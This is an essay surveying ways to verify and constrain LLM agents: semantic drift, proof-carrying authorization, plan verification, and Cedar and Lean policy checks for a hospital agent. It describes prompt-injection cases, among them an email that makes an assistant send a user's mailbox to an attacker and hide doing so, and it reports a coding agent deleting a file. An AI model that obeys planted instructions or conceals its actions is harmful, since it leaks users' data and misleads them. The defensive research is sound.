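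Most other work from 2026 instead uses "semantic drift" to mean the change in a message as agents pass it along. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents turned an experiment report into an advertisement, and a separate model, GPT-5, scored how far the advertisement had strayed from the report. Drift was pervasive, perhaps because the later agents had no access to the report. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) found that false content increased with drift along such chains.

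A single score does not show what kind of change occurred, so *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses three measures. The first is the distance between the embeddings of the original claim and each later version, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The second tests whether the original implies each later version and vice versa. If "the pump leaks" becomes "the pump leaks and has injured a worker", the new claim implies the old one but not the reverse, so an agent has added something. The third measures how much unsupported information, such as the injury, the agents add.

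These methods compare texts, so they cannot detect the misunderstanding about "high-risk cases". One agent can pass that instruction to the other word for word, with a distance of zero, and the two can still flag different cases. Low drift may not be a good sign either. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), which measures the distance between an agent's successive answers, points out that agents may also stop changing their answers because they have convinced each other of something false.

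For some terms, a company can prevent drift by fixing the vocabulary. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) reports that agents on an analytics platform referred to the same thing as "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" and "North Machining Area", because the field accepted any text. A list of permitted identifiers solves this without any statistics, but no such list exists for a word like "harmful".

### Agreement between agents and agreement with people

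Quine concluded that verdicts can never settle what a word refers to. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an attached part of a rabbit, so a speaker who meant "rabbit part" by "gavagai" would say yes and no in the same situations as one who meant "rabbit". He wrote that "the stimulus meaning would register no difference" (quoted in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, 2014).

Two companies' agents can give the same answers in a test and still mean different things by a word. Suppose a carrier's agent calls each parcel a "shipment" and the customer's agent uses the word for the whole order. Asked whether a photograph of a loading bay shows a shipment, both say yes if there are parcels and no if there are none. But at 20 euros per shipment, an order in three parcels costs 60 euros by the carrier's count and 20 by the customer's.

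The obvious remedy is to ask the agents how many shipments they see. Quine's critics similarly suggested pointing to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine replied that the words translated as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works. A company doesn't have to settle the question, because it only needs the agents to give the same answers when money or safety is at stake.

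It does need those answers to be right, and two agents can share a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of many models. In one collection of tests, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so their agreement may be less informative.

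As a group, models also use some of these words differently from people. In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models and a group of people rated the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotype associations from 1 to 5. The models disagreed noticeably less among themselves than the people did, but they gave the highest rating only 1.7 per cent of the time, while people gave it 5.2 per cent of the time. Two such models could easily pass a test of whether they agree on "extremely harmful" even though both use it too rarely. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models rank expressions of probability much as people do but generally interpret them as higher probabilities. Two agents could therefore agree on what "unlikely" means and still mislead the manager who reads their report.

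*Concept Alignment* (2024) draws on Quine to argue that fluent English is not enough to show that an AI system means what people mean, and that people and AI systems need to share the concepts behind the words. Schoenegger and colleagues deliberately require only that their agents' verdicts match, even if the agents' internal representations are quite different.

Their procedure would work just as well with a person in place of one of the agents. A company could have its own moderators judge the 59 or more events for "harmful" and certify the term only if an agent rarely contradicts them. This costs more than testing two programs against each other, and it requires moderators to agree among themselves, which they often won't for terms such as "hate speech". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that such words have no single correct interpretation, and that a model which settles on one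 deprives people of the chance to argue about what the word should cover.

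## Requests and plans that carry a proof

When two agents agree on what a request means, the receiver must still decide whether to act on it. It can search for a justification itself or require the sender to supply one as a proof. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, so requiring a proof leaves the harder work to the sender. Computer scientists developed this approach in the 1990s, first for programs from unknown sources and then for requests.

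### Programs with a proof attached

Operating systems sometimes run other people's code inside the kernel, the core of the system, which has access to all memory. A packet filter, for example, picks out the network traffic that an application wants to see, and an error in it could crash the machine. In 1997, Necula proposed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the kernel's designers publish a safety policy and that anyone submitting a program attach a proof that it obeys the policy.

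Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, give the example of a kernel that keeps a table with one entry for each user process. An entry consists of a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read both parts of its own entry, but may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The designers write this as a precondition, a statement that they guarantee to be true when the program starts. In simplified notation:

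MayRead(tag) ∧ MayRead(data) ∧ ( tag ≠ 0 → MayWrite(data) )

Suppose a program reads the tag, stops if it is zero, and otherwise writes to the data. A fixed procedure goes through the instructions and collects everything that must be true for each memory access to be allowed:

MayRead(tag) ∧ ( tag ≠ 0 → MayWrite(data) )

This formula follows from the precondition, so the programmer can prove it. If the program wrote without first checking the tag, the procedure would produce the unconditional formula MayWrite(data), which does not follow from the precondition.

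The kernel applies the same procedure to the code it receives and checks that the attached proof fits the resulting formula. If an attacker alters the code, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program is also safe. For a set of packet filters, the check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, after which the filters ran at full speed. The main difficulty was finding the proofs. Necula and Lee automated this step for their filters, which contained no loops, but no method can automate it for every program.

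### A request to read a file

*Proof-Carrying Authentication* (Appel and Felten, 1999) applied this division of labour to requests. Later authors call the method proof-carrying authorization because it determines what a requester may do.

In their example, Alice wants to read a file called foo on Bob's server. Bob doesn't know Alice's cryptographic key, but he trusts Charlie, who certifies which key belongs to whom. Bob's policy consists of three assumptions, which he shows to Alice:

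- A1: Charlie is a trusted authority on keys.
- A2: Kc is Charlie's key.
- A3: Alice controls "read foo", meaning that if Alice says "read foo", the server should let her.

Alice has two signed statements:

- S1: Ka signed "read foo".
- S2: Kc signed "Ka is Alice's key".

Three rules connect them. If k is p's key and k signed a statement, then p says that statement. If p controls a statement and p says it, then the statement holds. And a trusted authority on keys controls every statement about whose key is whose. Alice's proof has five steps:

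1. Charlie says that Ka is Alice's key (from A2 and S2).
2. Charlie controls the statement that Ka is Alice's key (from A1).
3. Ka is Alice's key (from steps 1 and 2).
4. Alice says "read foo" (from step 3 and S1).
5. Read foo (from A3 and step 4).

She sends the request, the two signed statements and the proof, which looks like this in the notation of the checker:

```
controls_e A3
  (keybind_e
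    (controls_e (trustedCA_e A1) (keybind_e A2 S2))
    S1)
```

The names ending in "_e" refer to the three rules, and the innermost brackets contain the first steps. Bob's server verifies the two signatures, confirms that A1, A2 and A3 are in its database, and checks that each rule fits the statements it is applied to. If Mallory signs "read foo" with her own key, step 4 fails, because Charlie has never certified that key as Alice's. Appel and Felten give the theorem's length as 84 words and the proof's as 123.

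The logic is so expressive that no program can find a proof for every true statement in it. This expressiveness lets participants define their own concepts, such as "controls", without changing the checker. Garg (2007) explains in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization* that requesters generally know why they should have access, so the limit on finding proofs causes little trouble in practice. If a file is open to administrators, its owner and anyone the owner has named, a server searching for a proof may have to explore all three possibilities, but the owner already knows which one applies.

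The purchasing agent could use the same method to back up its claim that the manager has approved invoice 4471. It would attach an approval signed with the manager's key, a certificate that the key belongs to a manager, and a proof like Alice's. The payments agent would no longer need access to the approval register, so the method suits companies that do not share their records. Bauer, Schneider and Felten (2002) built on the method partly for that reason in *A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*.

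If Charlie certifies the wrong key, an impostor can produce a valid proof. As written, Alice's request also has no date, so anyone who records it could send it again next year. Appel and Felten show how to add an expiry time to a statement.

### A plan written before the data arrives

A language-model agent usually decides on each action after reading the result of the last one. Meijer shows the danger of this with an email assistant that has two tools, `fetch_mail` and `send_email`. A user called Michelle asks it to fetch and summarise her emails. One of them claims that all mailbox contents must be backed up externally for legal compliance, and tells the assistant to send a summary to an outside address and not to mention doing so. The assistant sends the attacker the contents of her mailbox, then gives Michelle a summary that leaves out the malicious email.

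In his 2025 proposal, the model must write the whole plan before it sees any emails, in a restricted format that a program can analyse. For Michelle's request, the plan amounts to this:

```
emails_fetched = fetch_mail()
email_summary  = summarize_emails(emails_fetched)
return email_summary
```

The names on the left stand for results that do not exist yet. When the malicious email arrives, the plan is already fixed and contains no step that sends anything. The summarising tool may use a language model, so the email could still distort the summary, but it cannot add a tool call.

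The plan could also be harmful from the start. The model reads the descriptions of its tools before it plans, and an attacker may have added an instruction to one of them to also send every fetched mailbox to an outside address. Meijer therefore adds a verification step between generating the plan and executing it. The company states a data-flow rule with a source, a destination and a condition. Under this rule, nothing from fetched email may reach the body of an outgoing email if the recipient is outside the company's domain.

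Suppose the model has written this plan:

```
emails_fetched = fetch_mail()
email_summary  = summarize_emails(emails_fetched)
send_email(to: outside address, body: email_summary)
return email_summary
```

The verifier traces the fetched emails from step to step. They go into the summarising tool, so the summary counts as coming from them. The summary then goes into the body of an outgoing email whose recipient is outside the domain. That path is forbidden, so the verifier rejects the plan without reading any of the emails. It would accept the same plan if the recipient were a colleague inside the domain.

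The rule covers only the tools it names. If the assistant could also create calendar invitations, a plan could put the summary into one and invite the attacker. Meijer makes a small slip of this kind in his illustration, naming the tool `fetch_mail` in the example plan and `fetch_email` in the rule. A verifier that compared the names literally would find no source and allow the leak. The rule also stops Michelle from deliberately sending a summary to an outside lawyer, unless someone writes an exception.

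### Deleting two files

Data-flow rules restrict where information may go. To check that a plan does what the user asked for, the verifier also needs contracts. A contract states what must be true before an operation runs (its preconditions) and what the operation guarantees afterwards (its postconditions).

In Meijer's example of the agent that should delete only foo.txt and bar.txt, the tool `delete_file` accepts patterns, and \*.txt matches every text file. The model finds it simpler to call the tool once with \*.txt than twice with a file name each time. Let F be the set of files before an operation and F′ the set afterwards. The tool guarantees that every file x matching the pattern is gone:

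∀x ( x matches pattern → x ∉ F′ )

The request has this postcondition:

foo.txt ∉ F′ ∧ bar.txt ∉ F′

Both names match \*.txt, so the tool's guarantee implies that both files are gone. The plan is provably correct, even though it also deletes budget.txt.

With these contracts, the verifier would reject even the careful plan. After the first call, foo.txt is gone. The second call guarantees that bar.txt is gone, but the tool's contract doesn't cover files that don't match the pattern. Although nobody expects a deletion tool to restore files, the verifier can use only the contract, so it can't rule out that foo.txt has come back.

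John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A description of an action normally lists what the action changes, and in logic nothing follows from such a list about everything else. The usual remedy is a frame condition, which states that everything else stays the same. Meijer adds one to the tool's contract:

∀x ( x does not match pattern → ( x ∈ F′ ↔ x ∈ F ) )

The \*.txt plan still passes verification, although he concludes that it now fails. The new condition protects files that do not match the pattern, and budget.txt does match it. The old proof still works because it used only the tool's first guarantee, which has not changed, and a stronger contract for the tool can make more plans provable but cannot make any provable plan unprovable.

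To exclude the bad plan, the request itself needs a frame condition:

∀x ( x ≠ foo.txt ∧ x ≠ bar.txt → ( x ∈ F′ ↔ x ∈ F ) )

Now the verifier can find a counterexample. On a disk that contains budget.txt, the plan deletes a file that the request requires to stay. The careful plan passes if the tool's contract also has its frame condition, since each call then removes one file and leaves the rest alone. The four combinations give these results:

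| Frame condition in the tool's contract | Frame condition in the request | Delete \*.txt | Delete foo.txt, then bar.txt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| Yes | No | Accepted | Accepted |
| No | Yes | Rejected | Rejected |
| Yes | Yes | Rejected | Accepted |

Only the last row gives the right answer for both plans. Even then, the verifier is stricter than some disks require. If foo.txt and bar.txt are the only text files, deleting \*.txt does no harm, but the verifier must reject a plan that fails on even one possible disk.

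In a June 2026 talk, *In Code They Act, In Proof We Trust*, Meijer (2026) recalled that a coding agent had deleted one of his files while he was preparing the slides.

### The limits that a request leaves out

Someone who asks a colleague to delete two files does not add "and keep the others", because the colleague would take it for granted. Similarly, when the purchasing agent asks for Nordhaus to be paid, it means one payment to the supplier's usual account but does not say so. If the postcondition requires only that Nordhaus has received 12,000 euros, a plan that pays twice satisfies it.

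A system could add "and nothing else" to every request automatically. Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, moves in this direction by requiring the verifier to check that each plan does what the user asked and nothing else. This works well for the two files, and users don't have to think of budget.txt.

But somebody still has to decide what "else" covers. The frame condition above concerns only which files exist. A plan that deletes the two files and emails their contents to a competitor would satisfy it, as would one that overwrites budget.txt with zeros. A literal "nothing else" is impossible to satisfy, since deleting a file also changes the free space on the disk and perhaps an activity log. The engineers must list everything the tools can affect and mark the side effects they will accept.

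They can do this once for each tool, which is manageable. It does not help with a request such as "clear out the old drafts", where the user has not specified which files may go. A model has to propose a list of files, and the frame condition can then protect all the others. Whether the list is right depends on what the user intended, so a person may have to check it before the plan runs.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

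Suppose Michelle asks the assistant to carry out the ten tasks listed in an email. No model can write the full plan before someone opens the email. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call this kind of task data-dependent and compare ways of handling it in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

Their agents plan one step at a time and label every piece of data. An email from outside is labeled "untrusted", and so is anything a model derives from it. FIDES, an earlier agent from Microsoft, hides untrusted text from the planning model behind placeholders, which the model can pass to tools without reading the text. The model may open a placeholder if it has to, but from then on its decisions count as untrusted and every consequential action needs a person's approval, so an email with ten tasks requires ten approvals.

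Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that can ask Michelle to endorse the email instead. She approves it once, and the assistant then carries out all ten tasks. But her approval covers the whole email, including any line she may have overlooked.

Some data can be checked only while the plan is running. If Michelle wants her summary sent to whoever wrote to her last, the verifier cannot determine beforehand whether that address belongs to the company. The plan can include a test of the address, then send the summary if it is in the company's domain and ask Michelle otherwise. The verifier can prove that the sending step is reachable only through this test. Necula had described the same technique for programs, where inserting a check on an array position makes the proof easier. Meijer compares it to Java, which verifies most properties of a program before running it but checks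 array positions during execution.

An agent can check an address only if it has something to compare it with. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that had to copy the address of a software plugin from a Reddit thread and download the plugin. The thread contained a forged address, with "tpepe" in place of "tpope". The agent avoided the forgery because its language model had learned the real address. For an obscure plugin, the agent would probably have had no known address to compare with the forged one, and a rule against using addresses from the thread would have made the task impossible.

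### What happens to task success

In 2025 Meijer wrote that nobody had formally measured how planning in advance affects an agent's answers, though he expected it to help. Later studies have tested related designs rather than his.

Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in two earlier studies, of FIDES and a similar system called CaMeL, at up to 30 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. They consider the comparison unfair. The protected agents had to manage without any human help, while the unprotected ones could do whatever they liked, which in a real company would mean asking for approval at every consequential step. They therefore counted approvals as well. These are their results with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025:

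| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With unlimited approvals, the protected agents completed similar shares of the tasks. Using the related model o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7 per cent and Prudentia 73.2 per cent, but Prudentia needed about half as many approvals. For these counts, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, but they acknowledge that people who see many such prompts start to approve them without thinking.

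Hiding data can even improve results when the task does not require it. On a second benchmark, agents had to comment on posts or upvote them on simulated websites where attackers had planted instructions. On the simulated Reddit, the ordinary agent with o3-mini completed 25 per cent of its tasks and Prudentia completed 58.3 per cent. The planted text distracted the ordinary agent in 61.1 per cent of cases, whereas Prudentia's planning model never received it.

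Planning in advance is much harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and could stay short because the planner could list the possible cases beforehand. On a screen, each anticipated state, such as a pop-up window, typically needs its own fallback. Branches per plan rose from 3.7 to 39.7 across the sets of plans the paper compared. If the screen shows something that no branch covers, one error leads to the next.

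*The Default Trap* (2026) offers more indirect evidence, because its researchers gave agents plans instead of having them write their own. In customer-service tasks, a plan changed the success rate by −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. On 12 AgentDojo tasks, a Gemini model's success rate fell from 100 per cent without a plan to 86.1 per cent with one plan and 80.6 per cent with another. Twelve tasks are too few to settle whether planning first makes agents more reliable, as Meijer expects, but the results do not support that expectation.

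### Business rules as Horn clauses

Meijer's 2026 version replaces the JSON format with Horn clauses, which are rules with one conclusion and any number of conditions joined by "and". In *Return of the Theorem* he applies it to a car dealer's chatbot that a customer had persuaded to sell a car for one dollar. The dealer first has to write down the business rules, including a floor price for each model. If "←" stands for "if", the rule for customer c, model m, price p and floor price f might look like this:

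Allowed(c, m, p) ← Floor(m, f) ∧ p ≥ f

The chatbot answers the customer by writing a plan in the same language:

Deal(c, m, p) ← m = Chevy ∧ p = 1

The dealer's rules can be pictured as a table of every sale they allow, and the chatbot's plan as a table of every sale it could make. The plan is safe if every row of the second table also appears in the first. An SMT solver looks for a row in the second table that is missing from the first, which means values that make Deal(c, m, p) true and Allowed(c, m, p) false. If the floor price for the Chevy is 30,000 dollars, a sale at one dollar is such a row, and the verifier rejects the plan. If the chatbot had copied the floor-price condition into its plan, the solver would have found no counterexample.

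Meijer prefers this to Lean because anyone who can write database queries can read the rules, and because the solver works automatically. But a receiver that runs a solver has to do the search itself and trust a much larger program. In Necula's scheme, the sender searches for a proof and the receiver needs to trust only a small checker. Meijer also wants the model to supply a proof with each plan, and his talk doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements. AI Engineer's *Erik Meijer*, a conference biography, describes only the version in which an independent component checks the model's program and its proof.

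If the verifier cannot establish that a plan is safe, it discards the plan and has the model write another, which Meijer considers practical now that models produce code at almost no cost. This protects well against careless plans, but it does not catch problems the rules fail to cover, and each new attempt is another chance for the model to produce a plan with such a problem. If the dealer's rules cover only the price, the chatbot may offer the Chevy at 30,000 dollars with free repairs for life, and the plan will still pass the solver's check.

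## Translating a hospital agent's rules into Cedar

Meijer's car dealer has to write its business rules as Horn clauses before a solver can check a plan against them. Most organisations already have rules, but in English. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) of the company Sondera had language models translate a policy for a hospital agent into Cedar, a formal language for access rules. Researchers call this translation autoformalization. The team then replayed recordings of agents and counted how often the translated rules would have stopped them.

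The agents in the recordings were working on *MedAgentBench* (2025), a set of 300 tasks that clinicians wrote for agents with access to medical records. The tasks, such as looking up a patient's results or ordering a drug, take place in a simulated hospital system with 100 patients and more than 700,000 records.

### A policy that no hospital wrote

The benchmark tests whether agents complete their tasks and has no safety policy, so Hong, She and colleagues (2026) produced one for *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They automated the main steps to keep their own preferences out of the policy. GPT-5.2 wrote 50 rules from a description of the agent and its tools. A second program used a safety engineering method that derives requirements from possible harms. It produced 5,138 candidates, which sampling, merging and splitting reduced to 38 further rules.

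The resulting policy has 88 rules. A translation can be faithful to their text, but it can't be checked against the intentions behind them, because no author or hospital had any.

Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the rules, including some that only gave information and some for which the language model had assumed tools that did not exist. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57. The other 23 concerned matters such as neutral tone or unsupported statements. Of the 34 enforceable rules, one was already part of the benchmark, and ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. The team programmed the rest of the 34, also 23 rules, by hand.

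They then ran agents with three sets of tools. With GPT-5, agents that wrote their own web requests to the records system completed 64 per cent of the tasks. Agents with eight tools, one for each kind of request, completed 59 per cent, and adding the 23 hand-coded checks to those tools raised this to 67 per cent. That gain was statistically significant, so the checks did not make the agent less useful. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining what was wrong, and can correct its call instead of finishing with a wrong result.

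### The Cedar language

Amazon developed Cedar as an open-source language and has since built agent products on it. A Cedar rule has an effect ("permit" or "forbid"), a scope and optional conditions. The scope specifies who (the "principal") does what (the "action") to what (the "resource"). *How We Built Cedar* (2024) gives the example of a small task-list application in which one rule forbids interns from creating new lists.

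Programmers can write access rules in any programming language, but proving anything about those rules may then be very hard or impossible. Cedar's designers left out features that would cause this problem, so its compiler can turn every policy into decidable formulas for an SMT solver. A company that tidies up its rules can therefore check whether the new version permits exactly the same requests as the old one, as *Cedar* (2024) describes. The designers also modeled the language in Lean and proved important properties of it, which helps establish that Cedar applies rules correctly.

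### From a sentence to a blocked order

One rule in the hospital policy forbids any change to a record without explicit confirmation of the exact intended content. Reduced to a single tool, the Cedar version looks roughly like this:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
when {
  context.tool == "post_medication_request" &&
  context.session.pending_write_confirmed == false
};
```

Suppose a doctor writes, "Order 500 mg of amoxicillin for Anna Berg," and the agent looks up the patient and immediately tries to place the order. The call goes through these steps:

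- A separate program reads the conversation so far and sets the flag `pending_write_confirmed`. The flag is true only if the agent has repeated the patient's record number and date of birth, and the user's latest message confirms them. Here it is false.
- The program sends Cedar a request containing the agent, the action, the tool and the flag.
- Cedar finds a general rule that permits everything, and the rule above, which forbids this call. In Cedar, "forbid" overrides "permit".
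- The program around the agent blocks the call.

If the flag were missing altogether, the simplified rule would cause an error. Cedar ignores a rule that produces an error, so the general permission would let the order through. The full version in Mondl and colleagues' appendix avoids this by treating a missing flag as a missing confirmation.

The full version still doesn't match the English sentence, which requires confirmation of the exact content. The flag covers only the patient's identity. The agent could repeat Anna Berg's record number and date of birth, receive a "yes", and then order ten times the intended dose. Another rule requires a dose, a route and a time for each drug, but any dose satisfies it. None of the rules in the appendix would stop that order if it was otherwise complete and the doctor had confirmed that she checked for allergies.

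### A generator and two critics

First, an ordinary program reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and writes a schema, which lists the actions and data fields that rules may mention. Gemini 3 Pro then writes a set of Cedar rules from this schema, the tool descriptions, the agent's instructions and the policy. Two critics examine the rules and send their objections back to the model, which tries again.

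The first critic is Cedar's own set of checking tools. They reject rules that have syntax errors or mention a field missing from the schema, so they catch an invented tool such as `cancel_prescription`. They also check for empty rules, which can never have any effect, and for rules that contradict each other. All of these checks are deterministic. The model gets up to three further attempts to correct the errors they find.

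The second critic checks whether the rules match the English, using two calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first call assesses the rules against a list of criteria, and the second reviews that assessment. This is the only automatic check on faithfulness, and it is not a proof, because the language model's assessment may be wrong for the same reasons as the translation. Mondl and colleagues call the finished rules "formally verified", but the verification covers only their syntax, their fit with the schema and their consistency.

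The paper is also unclear about how much the second critic's judgement counts. In a diagram, the loop ends when the rules pass both critics, but according to the main text, it ends when they reach a quality threshold in the first critic's step. If the main text is right, the second critic's judgement on faithfulness is only advice to the generator.

Comments in the Cedar files record one mistranslation. An earlier rule blocked all urgent orders, although the policy allows them when the user asks for urgency. The rule was valid Cedar and fitted the schema. It is unclear from the comments whether the language model or a person found the mistake.

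### What the rules blocked

For the comparison, Mondl and colleagues added a second group of rules, which Claude Opus 4.7 copied from the code of Hong and colleagues' tools because they could not be derived from the policy text. They then applied the combined set to recordings from all three sets of tools, on the 300 ordinary tasks and on 50 adversarial tasks, in which a simulated user tries to get the agent to break a rule. One adversarial recording is missing from the last row of the table. The last column is the paper's totals minus its figures for runs with a write attempt.

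| Tasks | Tools | Runs breaking a hand-coded rule | Runs Cedar would block | With a write attempt | Without a write attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Web requests | 39.0% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary | Eight tools | 23.0% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary | Eight tools and 23 checks | 0.0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 78.0% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
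| Adversarial | Eight tools | 62.0% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial | Eight tools and 23 checks | 0.0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

The zeros in the third column follow from the set-up, since the checks that blocked bad calls were also the checks that counted them.

Cedar would have blocked at least one call in all 99 adversarial runs with a write attempt. It would also have done so in 253 of the 259 ordinary runs with a write attempt, where nobody was trying to trick the agent. Some of those blocks were surely right, because agents often skip steps that a policy requires even when users are honest. But nobody labelled the individual writes as proper or improper, so the figures cannot show whether the rules distinguish between them. A single rule forbidding all writes would have blocked calls in all 358 runs, six more than these rules did.

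Mondl and colleagues set out to measure coverage, not usefulness, and they interpret Cedar's block rate as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones. They write that this rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues found, but it is lower in both rows for web requests (30.3 against 39.0 per cent, and 72.0 against 78.0 per cent). Even where it is higher, stricter rules could explain the difference as easily as more rules.

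Counting the rules would measure coverage more directly, but the paper does not report how many of the 88 rules the translation covers. Its appendix contains 39 "forbid" rules, of which 20 come from the program code and 19 refer to 17 numbered points of the policy text. One point may combine several of the 88 rules, so these counts do not refute the claim of broader coverage, but they give it little support.

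The last column contradicts the paper's statement that runs without a write attempt could not be blocked. Unless the paper's two tables count runs differently, Cedar would have stopped 94 of the 216 ordinary runs in which an agent with eight tools only looked things up. At least two rules could be responsible. One blocks every call after a tool reports an error, even a harmless lookup. The other blocks queries for more than 50 entries.

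### The confirmation rules

Two rules blocked 416 calls each, more than any other rule. One is the rule on confirming the exact content, and the other requires the agent to repeat the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before a write. These are different requirements in English, but the Cedar version reduces both to a check of the same flag, which explains why the counts are identical.

Across all six rows of the table, Cedar would have blocked 352 runs with a write attempt. The missing confirmation accounts for 416 blocked calls, so it could explain nearly all of those runs, although Mondl and colleagues do not break the figures down by run. These blocks may well be faithful to the policy, which does require confirmation. In a working hospital, they might also cause little delay, since the agent would ask the doctor for confirmation and place the order a few seconds later.

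A recording cannot show this, because the recorded agent has already acted and cannot respond to the block. Hong and colleagues ran their checks live, so they could report how many tasks the agents completed. A similar live run with the Cedar rules would show whether agents obtain the confirmation and finish their work or get stuck.

Some would probably get stuck, because another rule blocked 280 calls for a reason unrelated to confirmation. This rule came from the program code and requires any service order that states a priority to use "stat", meaning immediate. A rule from the policy text forbids "stat" unless the user has asked for urgency. Together, the two rules block any order that states a priority and that the user has not called urgent. A search for contradictions might not reveal this, because orders that the user has called urgent can still pass.

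### Agreement in every reachable state

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a precise criterion for a faithful translation, called mutual entailment. The text and the formal policy must make the same decision about every action, in every state that the system can reach. Let N be the natural-language text and P the formal policy. Then for every reachable state s and every action a:

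N permits a in s ↔ P permits a in s

The arrow from right to left protects patients by requiring that P permit only what N permits, and the arrow from left to right keeps the agent useful by requiring that P permit everything N permits. A single disagreement shows that a translation fails, and the hospital rules contain disagreements in both directions. The text forbids the tenfold dose, but the Cedar rules permit it. For the other direction, suppose a doctor orders a drug by telephone on Monday and on Tuesday explicitly asks the agent to record the order with Monday's date. The policy text allows backdating on explicit instruction, but one of the rules copied from the program code blocks any medication order dated more than an hour from the present.

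A person can find such cases by reading, but no program can prove there are none. Cedar's solver can find every request on which two Cedar policies differ, but only because both are formal. To compare P with an English text, a program has to interpret the text, which may be ambiguous at every level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that any automatic procedure for judging whether the two agree is probabilistic. Sondera's second critic is one such procedure.

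The paper therefore proposes relaxing the criterion and names three open problems. The first is "grounding". Comparing N and P requires first fixing the facts and concepts that both depend on, such as which data count as sensitive. The hospital policy requires the agent to retrieve only what is needed, and Sondera's version forbids queries for more than 50 entries, a number that a comment in the file calls a heuristic. An agent may therefore request 50 irrelevant blood values in one query but not 60 relevant ones. Whether the limit agrees with the text depends on what a given task needs, which neither the text nor the policy defines.

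The second problem, "checkability", is whether restricting the form of the text and the policy could make comparing them reliable enough to support a meaningful guarantee. Attempto's controlled English would be a strong restriction of this kind. The third problem concerns the translator. It should be able to update the policy when the agent's task changes, and it should come with a limit on how far its output can diverge from the text. The Sondera loop has no such limit. Its judge assesses one set of rules, and its error rate is unknown.

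### What Cedar cannot remember

Cedar is stateless. It decides each request from the information supplied with it and keeps no record of earlier requests, so by itself it cannot enforce a rule that a lookup must come before an order, or keep the running total needed to stop split payments.

Mondl and colleagues work around this with the program that reads the conversation and passes flags to Cedar. Of the 19 rules from the policy text, 12 depend on such flags, so much of the difficult work happens outside Cedar, the language that makes proofs possible. For example, the flag for the allergy check becomes true when an earlier message from the user matches a pattern of words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". A doctor who writes "I have not checked for allergies" might set it to true. Cedar would then correctly apply its rule to a false premise and permit the order.

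Other premises come from the agent itself. One rule permits access to records only if the stated purpose is "patient care", but the agent fills in the purpose. A policy engine can check that the field contains those words, but an agent looking up a celebrity's diagnosis could write them too.

Planned extensions would add rules about the order of actions and let the policy engine consult the agent's history. The need for these extensions may vary by field. Hong and colleagues examined the hospital benchmark and two others, one for customer service and one for cars, and judged that program code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements. Only five of the 93 needed reasoning about the order of events or about where information flows, and all five were in the hospital policy.

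Cedar can also only permit or forbid an action. It cannot make an agent tell the doctor that an order has failed, for example, and it cannot stop the agent from giving false information in conversation, because conversation involves no tool call.

### Lean verifiers for a telephone company

*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses proof more extensively in the translation. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a formal specification of a policy in Lean. It then writes verifiers, which are small programs that check an agent's actions. For each verifier, it also writes a proof that the program is sound and complete, meaning that its verdicts match the corresponding rule in the specification. Lean checks the proofs, so a person needs to read only the specification.

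This closes the gap between the specification and the program that enforces it, but Bhat and colleagues leave the gap between the English and the specification to human review. Such a review is easier than reading the complete verifiers, but a reviewer who overlooks that "exact content" has become "identity" will approve a verifier that enforces the wrong rule, even though its proof is correct.

Unlike the Sondera experiment, this one ran live and measured the agents' success. While the agent works, the verifiers examine its intermediate steps and send it an explanation when it breaks a rule. They check changes to records before the agent can carry them out. After five unsuccessful corrections, the agent gives no answer. The main test gave a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, 114 customer-service tasks for a telephone company. The score combines completing the task with following the required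 steps and is averaged over four attempts.

| Verifiers | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 32.17% |
| From the policy text alone | 42.11% |
| Also from recorded runs | 71.10% |
| Also from the individual request | 87.70% |
| Written in Lean, with proofs | 83.77% |

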